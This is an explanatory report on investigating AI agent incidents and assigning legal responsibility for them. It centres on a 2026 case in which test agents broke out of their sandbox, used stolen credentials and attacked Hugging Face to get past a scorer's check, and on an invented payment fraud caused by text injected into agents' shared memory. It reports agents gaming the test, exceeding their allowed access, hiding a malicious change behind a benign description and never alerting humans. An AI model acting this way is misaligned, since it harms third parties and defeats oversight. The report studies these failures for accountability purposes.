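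Wijk and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the three knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They acknowledge that this influenced some drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and argue that giving outsiders early access sets a valuable precedent.

The report itself contains some evidence of their independence. They asked for better data when the first set was too narrow, and published an account of the agents' motives that differs from OpenAI's. But other researchers cannot check the transcripts, so readers have to trust the judgment of the three about what to leave out or soften.

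### How reliable the AI analysts were

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they delegated most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, selected examples and wrote summaries. Their output ran to well over a thousand pages, so people could check only part of it.

The researchers caught several kinds of error:

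| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing data | An early chart left out a large amount of data, which nobody noticed for some time |
| Invention | An analyst reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist |
| False positives | A search for agents that had considered alerting a person returned ten cases, of which three to six were real |
| Too broad a search | An early search for deception missed a form of it that a later, more specific search found |
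| Taking the agent's side | An analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive |

The last error is the most worrying for an investigation. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The researchers had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. An investigator who accepted that reasoning would treat the attackers' agreement with each other as permission.

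The analysts may also have had a reason to mislead, because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack and was in effect examining its own conduct. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but are not confident they would have detected them. A model from another company would have reduced this risk, though probably not the ordinary errors. OpenAI also might not have let an outside provider process its transcripts.

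The researchers think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that the inquiry would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Both points seem right. The researchers measured the coverage of their data and the accuracy of their timestamps, but they give no overall error rate for the analysts. Hugging Face's first disclosure likewise reports GLM-5.2's speed but not its accuracy. An investigator could estimate the error rate by having people label a random sample of passages before the analysts see them, or by inserting known events and counting how many the analysts find.

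Until someone does this, some findings deserve more trust than others. A simple text search identified the agents that had used the board, and the random sample supports the result. The figure of 700 attackers is less reliable because it depends on a model's judgement of what counted as taking part, and summaries of what an agent was trying to do are even less reliable.

### Stealing solutions or studying the scorer

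The accounts of motive changed as investigators saw more:

| Date | Source | Main motive | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | None given | Its own logs and the attack's commands |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | Stealing the test's solutions | Recovered logs and the datasets that the agents had opened |
| 26 August | Wijk and colleagues | Learning how the scorer worked | The agents' messages and reasoning |
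| 26 August | OpenAI | Finding or stealing solutions | Its own review of the runs |

Hugging Face's 27 July explanation was a reasonable inference, and the company presented it as an inference. The company could see agents searching for material connected with the test, but not that they already had the flags.

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not just submit it, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. Many also believed their tasks were impossible, so there might be no honest solution to steal. They needed a way to get past the scorer's check, and they hoped Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs that would show how the check worked.

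The agents attacked another company partly to get around this check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't have it. They could have submitted their calculated flags and passed.

Wijk and colleagues had analysts label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, on the morning of 11 July. Agents could have more than one reason: 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it, 89 cited solutions or records of other runs, and 66 cited shared infrastructure or credentials. In addition, 44 were exploring opportunistically, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help the group. When the analysts had to pick one main reason for each agent, they picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

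These numbers favour the scorer as the motive, but less strongly than the headline finding suggests. The two motives overlap, since a record of an earlier run might contain both a solution and clues about the scoring. The researchers also did not have time to check the labels in detail, and the reasons come only from what the agents wrote. The agents already had the flags, which is stronger evidence than the counts because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of their motives.

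Rerunning the task with instructions that say the scorer checks only the flag could test the explanation. Agents that were trying to satisfy the scorer should then submit their calculated flags and leave Hugging Face alone, while agents that were trying to find genuine solutions should keep looking for them. Nobody has reported running this test.

The records do count against two other explanations, that the agents thought they had permission and that they wanted to do damage. Their instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw, and in the transcripts the analysts checked, agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One agent refused to join for that reason, but most went ahead, and none alerted a person. As for wanting to do damage, Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune that every destructive command the agent sent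 to the cloud service was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out.

### The causes, level by level

The motive explains why agents that could attack Hugging Face chose to. It does not explain why hundreds of them were in a position to, or why nobody stopped them. The table sorts the conditions behind the incident and shows how far anyone has tested them:

| Level | Condition | Evidence | Tested or inferred |
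|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Tasks that no model had solved | They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board | Inferred |
| Task | Very large budgets for reasoning | Agents with more reasoning effort used the board more | Inferred, from budgets that OpenAI set |
| Access | Credentials shared by many agents | Agents used them to gain control of Artifactory in June | Removed in July, and the board returned |
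| Model | Training for persistence and collaboration | Probing outside the task increased during training | Inferred |
| Safeguards | No production instructions or harness | Attacks on infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added them | Tested in new runs, with preliminary results |
| Monitoring | No automatic review of risky actions | A review model would have flagged most dangerous actions in the runs tested | Tested on old runs |
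| Response | OpenAI let the run continue in June and restarted tests in July | OpenAI's account of its decisions | Inferred |

**Impossible tasks.** In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. Part of this association may reflect time, because agents work longer on hard tasks and have more opportunity to find the board. Some unsolved tasks may also be solvable, although the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited as intended. Rerunning the test without the 198 tasks would show how much they mattered.

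**Shared credentials.** OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new runs on 5 and 6 July, which provided a rough test of whether the agents needed them. The agents had a new message board by 8 July, so the credentials, though a cause of the June compromise, were not necessary for the July one. The more basic condition was a server that every agent could write to and every other agent could read.

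The June episode may still have contributed through training. OpenAI notes that the agents behind the new board ran on a model trained while an earlier board was in use. If that model learned to look for other agents' messages, replacing the server would not have removed that behavior.

**Training for persistence.** OpenAI had trained the main model to keep working and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that out-of-bounds probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had both increased as the run went on. In some cases, training had rewarded an agent for getting around a broken task. Training is therefore a likely cause, but OpenAI has not reported retraining the model without those rewards to see whether the behaviour disappears.

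The model's 95% share of the attackers does not show that it was more likely to attack than the other model, because the published reports do not give its share of all the agents in the test. If that share was also 95%, agents running on the two models attacked at the same rate.

**Safeguards and monitoring.** The hundredfold drop is the closest anyone has come to a counterfactual replay of this incident. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI changed the instructions and the harness together, so we can't tell which change helped. OpenAI also doesn't report the number of runs or name the model it tested. If that wasn't the main model in the attack, the effect on the agents that led the attack could be smaller.

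OpenAI also claims that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it doesn't explain how it worked this out. Even if the claim is true, the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

**Response.** On 27 June someone got an alert, found the cause, and let the run continue. If OpenAI had stopped the run then and paused the tests until it understood the message board, the July attack would not have happened, because the agents that carried it out would not have been running. A later test might still have led to a similar attack unless OpenAI also changed the tasks, the training or the sandbox.

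Hugging Face's systems also made the attack possible because they ran code hidden in uploaded datasets, a flaw the company has since fixed. But the agents had looked for any route that might help them and had already broken into Artifactory and the sandbox at Modal. Without this flaw, they might have found another at Hugging Face or moved on to a different company.

The best candidates for a root cause are the server that let supposedly isolated agents reach each other and the internet, and the lack of a rule requiring OpenAI to stop a run once agents broke out of their limits. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the research environment. It also now expects teams to pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June the responders had confirmed the alert was real, so the new rule would have called for a pause.

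## Deciding who is responsible

The July intrusion depended both on OpenAI letting a test continue after its agents had broken out of their limits and on Hugging Face's servers running code hidden in uploaded datasets. Few people would conclude that the two companies are therefore equally responsible. Responsibility also differs from blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that an excuse can reduce blame while leaving responsibility in place.

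### What counts besides causation

Responsibility depends mostly on four further considerations. Control is whether a party could have prevented the harm. Foreseeability is whether a careful party in the same position would have expected harm of this kind, and knowledge is what the party actually knew. Duty is whether a law, a contract or a role required the party to act.

The supplier in the $9,400 case shows why control and foreseeability matter. Without its invoice there would have been no payment to misdirect, so the invoice passes the but-for test. But the supplier had no control over the agents and no reason to expect the fraud. The company that ran the agents controlled the waiver below $10,000 and had reason to expect the fraud, because false changes of bank details are a well-known scheme. The framework maker controlled the default that let any agent write to the shared memory, though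 it may not have known that customers would keep bank details there. The model provider probably knew that its models sometimes obey hidden instructions, but it did not decide what the models could pay for.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) cites a framework with a longer list of nine factors, including role, capability, intent and character. In HANSARD, Sardianos and colleagues trace who acted on whose behalf from each agent up to a person or company, then weigh each one by foreseeability and its power to intervene. They do not specify the weights, and most disputes would be about those.

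### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Causation is normally all or nothing. In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure with degrees:

responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the party. A party that is not a cause has zero responsibility. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter's responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one supporter's vote was decisive, so k is 5 and each supporter's responsibility is 1/6.

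In the variant where two reader agents both write the false account number, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In the original case, the hidden text and the waiver each have a degree of 1, because removing either would have prevented the loss (assuming the clerk would have phoned the supplier). The degrees are therefore not shares of the damage. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified audits of agent systems, states that they need not add up to one.

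*AUDITA* gives each principal the highest degree of responsibility that any of its agents' messages reached. If one supplier ran ten interchangeable reader agents and all ten wrote the false number, each message would get 1/10, and so would the supplier, although it alone could have prevented the loss. Treating the supplier as a single party would give it a degree of 1, so investigators have to choose whether to assess messages or principals before they calculate degrees.

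Sardianos and colleagues hold that 1/(1 + k) does not fit the modified definition of causation they use, because k counts changes to things that the modified definition holds fixed. *AUDITA* gets the same degrees of responsibility by using the size of the cause instead of k. In the 11–0 vote, the smallest joint cause is a group of six voters, which again gives 1/6.

Blame adds what the party believed when it acted. For each situation s that it thought possible, the calculation multiplies the probability it gave that situation by the responsibility it would then have had:

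blame = Σ Pr(s) × responsibility(s)

Suppose the manager who approved the waiver had considered the coming year. The probabilities are invented:

| Situation | Responsibility of the waiver | Probability, no warning | Probability, after a fraud warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false account number leads to a loss | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| One does, and a confirmation would have stopped it | 1 | 6% | 30% |
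| One does, but the clerk would have clicked "yes" anyway | 1/2 | 4% | 20% |

The manager's blame is 0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × ½ = 0.08 without a warning and 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × ½ = 0.40 after one. The warning makes the blame five times as high, although the waiver and the loss are the same.

This measure rewards ignorance, because a manager who had never thought about fraud would score close to zero. A court would normally ask what a reasonably careful manager would have believed, so someone would also have to supply the probabilities that such a manager would have assigned.

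### How people assign blame

*Responsibility in multi-agent sequential decision-making*, a 2026 study with human subjects by Saxena and colleagues, provides the evidence that formal measures do not reliably match people's judgments. Sardianos and colleagues cite this study.

Other experiments suggest that the formulas miss a distinction people make between giving an instruction and choosing a harmful way to carry it out. In one condition of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to make money, and the second decided on its own to do it by hacking banks. Participants assigned more causality, blame and foreseeability to the party that did the hacking, whether it was the human or the AI. The but-for test alone would not distinguish between the two parties, since the theft needed both the instruction and the hacking.

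An AI system is not a legal person, so the law cannot make it pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign the blame they would have given to the AI. The study used four cases, including a voice-cloning scam and a loss of data, and 199 US participants each acted as a juror in two of them. They first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that the AI could not bear fault, and divided it again among the other three.

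In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim instead of all going to the deployer. The range is wide because the figure depends on how the shift is calculated. Participants judged short written cases alone, without lawyers or a jury's discussion, so the result is better evidence that blame shifts this way than of how much it would shift in court.

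These experiments count against using a formula to decide a case, but they don't show that the jurors were right, since people who blame the victim for the machine's error are a poor standard for judging a formula. The more basic problem, as with Shapley values, is that the result depends on choices that each side will make to suit itself. An investigator can use the degrees of responsibility to show a court who could have prevented the harm and how many others would also have had to act. Using them to divide the damages by percentage would make the result look more precise than those choices allow.

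### What a claimant has to prove

The $9,400 payment leads to two separate disputes. The supplier wants its invoice paid, and the company wants its money back from someone. Each legal route requires different proof:

| Route | What the claimant or prosecutor has to prove | Main obstacle in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A binding promise, a breach of it and, for damages, a resulting loss | The vendor's terms may promise little and cap the damages |
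| Negligence | A duty of care, a breach, factual causation, a close enough connection with the injury, and damage | Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, and the company itself waived the check |
| Product liability | A defect, a kind of damage that the law covers, and a causal link between them | Lost money alone is usually not covered damage |
| Criminal law on unauthorised access | Intentional access to a computer without permission | Nobody has identified the fraudster, and no vendor intended the fraud |

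The supplier has the easiest case because it delivered the goods and has not been paid. It normally doesn't need to explain what went wrong inside the company's agent system. That may change if the fraudster wrote from the supplier's own hacked mailbox. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a dispute over an email fraud, a US appeals court held that responsibility for the loss should depend on which side was better placed to prevent it. In that case, the email vendor's records could matter more to the supplier's claim than any replay of the agents' actions.

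The company's claim against its vendors depends first on the contract. Nguyen and colleagues note that a model developer and a deployer are usually both corporations that can agree in advance who bears which risk. If the framework maker had promised in the contract that "only authorised agents can change supplier records", the company would not have to show that the framework maker was careless, but many software contracts contain no promise that specific.

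Negligence law usually uses the but-for test for factual causation. When two events would each have been enough for the harm, some lawyers instead use the NESS test, under which an event is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with its own definition of causation. With two reader agents, A's write passes the NESS test. The write, the waiver and the payer agent's reliance on the memory were together enough for the loss, and the other two would not have been enough without the write.

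California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The framework maker therefore could not defend against the company's claim by arguing that the reader agent made its own decision. But the statute does not make anyone liable. The company would still have to prove every element of its claim, and the framework maker could still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to the company's waiver.

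### The European rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove. If a claimant showed that a defendant had breached a duty of care, the directive would have allowed a court, under certain conditions, to presume that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output, though the defendant could rebut this. The notice withdrawing the proposal appeared in October 2025, so each country's ordinary rules still govern fault-based claims.

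The EU has adopted a new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. Member states have until the same date to write the new directive into national law. A claimant therefore has to check both the national statute and the date the product was placed on the market.

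The claimant does not have to prove carelessness, only a defect, damage and a causal link. The Directive also helps with the proof:

1. If the claimant presents enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
2. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
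3. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. These rules suit agent systems, where the provider often holds the only record of a model call, but the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has. A provider that stored no inputs or outputs has nothing to disclose, and the claimant would have to rely on the other presumptions.

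None of this would help with the $9,400, because only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or loss of data. Property and data in professional use are excluded. If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, the owner could claim the cost of recovering them. A company that paid a fraudster cannot claim, and neither could a private person who lost only money. The withdrawn directive was not limited to private persons, so its withdrawal matters more for businesses.

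### When agents from several companies combine

A single claim can involve parts from several companies, and the usual doctrines fit this poorly. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes an agent from company X that hands a task to one from company Y, which calls a third from company Z. Three problems follow:

- The law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts, but here an agent may choose them while it runs.
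- Employer-style liability requires a principal who authorised the action, and nobody may have authorised this combination.
- Joint wrongdoers can share liability, but a court needs a record of what passed between the agents to work out each one's contribution.

Under AB 316, X cannot blame the autonomy of an AI system that it developed or used, but the statute does not specify how much X owes when the error arose from the interaction between its agent and Y's. Srinivasan lists three rules that legislators could adopt to settle this.

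Joint and several liability lets the victim collect everything from any one of the companies at fault, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. The victim doesn't have to work out the shares, and the risk that one company cannot pay falls on the others, which chose to connect their systems. However, a company with a trivial share of the fault can have to pay the whole bill. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim and a rich defendant are each 1% at fault and a poor defendant is 98% at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant.

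They nevertheless favour this rule for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, because of how jurors reassign the AI's share of the blame. Suppose a juror assigns 50% of the fault for a $100,000 loss to the deployer, 30% to the AI and 10% each to the user and the victim. The juror then splits the AI's share equally between the user and the victim, leaving them with 25% each. If each defendant owes only its own share and the user has no money, the victim gets $50,000. Under joint liability, the deployer also covers the user's share and pays $75,000. The victim would have been entitled to $90,000 if the deployer had absorbed the AI's whole share, so joint liability still leaves the victim bearing the $15,000 that the juror reassigned to them.

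Proportional liability makes each company liable only for its own share of the fault. It is fairer to small suppliers and lets companies insure against a predictable risk. But it depends on evidence that agent systems often don't keep, and the victim bears any share that nobody can prove or pay. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions allocates fault this way between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases.

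Under the third rule, the developer of the orchestrating agent would be presumed primarily responsible unless the developer proved otherwise. This gives the victim one obvious defendant and gives the developer a strong reason to log every handover. But the orchestrator may have done nothing wrong, like the coordinating agent in the purchasing case. The rule is also hard to apply in systems where no agent is clearly in charge, and other suppliers might take less care if they expected the orchestrator's developer to pay.

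The EU's new Product Liability Directive imposes joint liability in the cases it covers. If an attacker contributed to the damage, the manufacturer of a defective product still owes the victim the same amount.

### Who would pay for the $9,400

Suppose company X supplied the reader agent and company Y the coordinating agent and the shared memory. A court that allows the claim puts 40% of the fault on the purchasing company for the waiver, 35% on Y and 25% on X. The purchasing company can recover at most 60% of its loss, or $5,640:

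| Rule | If everyone can pay | If Y is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | $5,640 from X or Y | $5,640 from X |
| Proportional shares | $2,350 from X and $3,290 from Y | $2,350 from X |
| Presumption against the orchestrator | $5,640 from Y, unless it rebuts the presumption | Nothing from Y, and perhaps $2,350 from X |

The choice of rule matters to the victim mainly when a party is insolvent or an incomplete trace leaves the parties' shares of responsibility unclear. If the purchasing company had built the coordinating agent itself, a presumption against the orchestrator would weaken that company's own claim.

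A single email from Y could change the outcome more than the choice between these rules. Suppose Y had emailed the company in March, warning it not to let every agent write bank details and explaining how to turn this off. Y would then have a good argument that it met its duty, because the company knew of the danger and had control over it. If the court raised the company's share of the fault from 40% to 49%, the company could still recover $4,794. At 50%, it would recover nothing in US states that bar claimants who are at least half at fault. In the few states with contributory negligence, it would recover nothing even at 1%. If Y had instead given no warning and had described the shared memory as safe for payments, most of the fault could move to Y.

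The 300 replays would give the same result in all of these versions. They show that the hidden text redirected the payment, but the outcome of the dispute over money depends on who knew what in March.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors adjust their findings to avoid such thresholds. In a third round, a calculator showed participants what each percentage would mean in dollars. They rarely moved a party across a threshold. When they changed their verdicts, they gave reasons other than the legal rule or the money, so a court might not notice when a threshold had influenced a finding.

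### Criminal intent and the 2026 intrusions

OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to enter another company's servers, which would probably be a crime if a person did it. The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information. Another is recklessly causing damage through such access.

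*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that the second offence could apply to OpenAI. The company tested highly capable hacking agents with safeguards off and a path to the internet, which a prosecutor could describe as recklessness. That is plausible, and recklessness would be enough for the damage, but the access itself must be intentional. OpenAI meant its agents to break into the test's targets, but nothing published shows that anyone at the company meant them to enter Hugging Face.

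Schneier asks how the case differs from the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. Robert Morris had not intended the damage, but he had intended the access, since he wrote the worm to spread to computers that he had no permission to use. The courts upheld his conviction. Similarly, in *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a civil case that Cohen and colleagues also cite, the carmaker deliberately sent an update to its customers' cars but did not intend the damage. No court has yet ruled on intent where an AI system carried out the intrusion.

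Many of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, which may support a finding that the models knew it was. But a company's criminal intent normally comes from its employees, and a model is neither an employee nor a legal person, so the agents' reasoning does not establish OpenAI's intent. A message showing that staff knew the agents were inside Hugging Face and let them continue would change that conclusion. OpenAI says it did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. However, its staff knew on 27 June that agents had broken out, which supports a finding of recklessness.

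Hugging Face would face the same obstacle if it sued under the CFAA, because a civil claim also requires a violation of the Act. It could avoid this obstacle by bringing an ordinary negligence claim, but it would then have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and that the law covers its losses.

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs the US attorney general to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues think companies may now face new legal exposure. The order may make prosecution more likely, but prosecutors must still prove every element of the offence. Cohen and colleagues also advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, along with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it. Such a record can be a good defence against a charge of recklessness, but it can also prove that the company knew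 the risk.

British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the relevant Act dates from 1990 and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can do such harm should be an offence.

No prosecutor had filed criminal charges over the incidents by 13 October 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*). States have moved faster, using their civil powers. Alabama announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August, Delaware's subpoena became public in early November, and California sued on 16 November.

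California's complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains. The state does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. It argues that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing and that the danger to others outweighs the value of unsafe tests. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The warnings of 27 June and 5 July are therefore likely to matter more than why the agents acted as they did.

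California also states in the complaint that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were necessarily attacks on outsiders. California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court might count them differently. California also demands that OpenAI change its testing and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

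Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Even if it passes, prosecutors could not use it to punish anyone for the July intrusion, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

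## What proof is needed, and who should judge

California sued OpenAI in a civil court, so it has to meet a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor would. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that each disputed fact is more likely than not to be true, which US lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. Some claims, including fraud in many states, need "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Regulators' standards depend on the law they apply. US federal agencies generally use the preponderance standard in formal hearings. In EU competition cases, the European Commission needs evidence precise and consistent enough to establish the infringement, and courts will probably expect something similar for fines under the AI Act.

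Replays can help to meet the civil standard. Suppose harm occurs in a share p₁ of the runs as recorded and in a share p₀ after one change. If the change never causes a loss by itself, the chance that it would have prevented the actual loss is

(p₁ − p₀)/p₁

In the invented replays of the $9,400 payment, 96 of 100 runs ended in a loss. Restoring the check on payments below $10,000 prevented 84 of those losses, or 88%, so the loss probably would not have happened without the waiver. But if the clerk would have phoned the supplier only half the time, the check would have prevented only 40 of the 96 losses, or 42%, and the waiver would fail the civil test. Courts do not decide cases by formula, but the calculation shows that the clerk's past phone records might be more useful than another 100 replays.

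### Daubert, Rule 702 and the stalled Rule 707

A US federal judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough before a jury hears the expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
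- The expert applied them reliably to the case.

*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) gave judges factors to consider when deciding whether to admit expert testimony: whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether it has passed peer review, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists accept it. No single factor is decisive. The threshold for admitting an expert is the same in civil and criminal trials, although the standard for the verdict differs. Some state courts, including New York's, ask mainly whether specialists accept the method.

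A log entry showing that the payer agent requested a transfer is a record of an event, so the company mainly has to prove that the entry is genuine. An attribution tool's conclusion that the failure began at step 3 is more like an expert's opinion. If a human expert relies on the tool, Rule 702 applies. The rules are less clear if a manager with no technical knowledge tells the jury what the tool concluded. For example, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

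Proposed Rule 707, which is not in force, was meant to close this gap by applying Rule 702's tests to machine output offered without an expert. The judiciary published a draft in August 2025, and the comments were divided. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that plaintiffs' lawyers feared the rule would make it harder to use routine evidence such as location data. Other commentators, including the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that courts already face AI evidence offered without experts, especially in criminal cases.

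In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to advance the rule and revised the draft. The revised draft would ordinarily require a human expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. The other side would also have to receive reasonable notice.

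Technical experts who spoke to the committee on 15 October struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, the earliest date for the rule is more than three years after May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

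The committee has also drafted a rule on faked evidence, which it is holding in reserve. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present evidence of this. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. The draft covers text, so it could apply to a disputed trace. A company with a hash-chained log and published roots could meet that standard far more easily than one with an editable text file.

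### Could each method withstand a challenge?

The methods of investigation differ in how well they meet the Daubert factors:

| Method | Has anyone tested it? | Known error rate | What the other side needs to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash-chained log | Yes, with deliberate deletions | Almost zero for changes after publication, unknown for events that nobody recorded | The log and the published values |
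| Attribution tool | Yes, on benchmarks | High for the step, unknown for a company's own system | The full trace and the same tool |
| Counterfactual replay | Mostly on simulated or artificial cases | Sampling error only | The model, the saved state and the stubs |
| Tracing of harmful text | Yes, on planted attacks | Known for those attacks, unknown for ordinary incidents | Every input to the model |
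| Tests of a model's motive | In a few case studies | None, because nobody knows the true motive | The model and all the prompts |
| Fault tree or CAST | Long use in safety engineering | None | The documents and interviews behind it |
| Summaries by AI analysts | Spot checks | No overall rate | The source records, the prompts and the model |

The interval that replay produces covers only chance differences between runs, though it can be mistaken for an error rate. A judge would also want to know how often investigators who use replay name the wrong cause, for instance because the restored system differs from the original. According to Sardianos and colleagues, the largest gap in HANSARD is that it leaves open when a replay is valid.

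Researchers could measure investigators' error rate by planting known causes in, say, 50 incidents and giving the records to investigators who do not know the answers. Even if the investigators named the right cause every time, the 95% Wilson interval for their error rate would reach 7%. Until someone runs such a test, an expert can defend a replay by showing that the unchanged system reproduces the incident and by disclosing every stub. An attribution tool's answer would probably not be enough on its own, because these tools often name the wrong step.

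Investigators who use AI may also have to hand over their prompts. In a lawsuit over a 2020 explosion in Houston, an engineer hired by 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during pretrial questioning, although the court had not ordered it. In one prompt, the engineer asked ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury assigned 3M 30% of the fault in a $61.5 million verdict. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes this case and a federal one, *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, in which a magistrate judge ordered an expert to disclose prompts as part of the expert's method. That order is on hold while another judge reviews it. Investigators should assume that opposing lawyers will read every prompt they write to an AI analyst.

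### HANSARD's grades of evidence

Sardianos and colleagues limit what an investigator may claim by the kind of evidence available:

| Grade | Evidence | What the investigator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account that fits the trace but rests only on correlation | A hypothesis to test, which does not count as evidence |
| E1 | A sealed trace from one recorder, with proof that nobody altered it and that no entry is missing | What the record contains, plus advice on repairs |
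| E2 | E1 plus replays, with the interval and the limits of the search for causes | That an event caused the harm |
| E3 | E2 plus agreement from independent recorders in other organisations | That a named principal was behind it |

The attainable grade depends on what the deployer arranged before the incident:

| Readiness level | Arrangements | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No sealed recording | E0 |
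| L1 | A list of recorded channels, the data needed for replays, and thresholds declared in advance | E2 |
| L2 | L1 plus standing commitments between organisations to publish hashes of their logs and disclose the contents under legal process | E3 |

In this scheme, work after the incident cannot make up for arrangements that were not made before it. Sardianos and colleagues expect most investigations to reach only E1, and they warn that naming a culprit on such evidence leads to confident mistakes.

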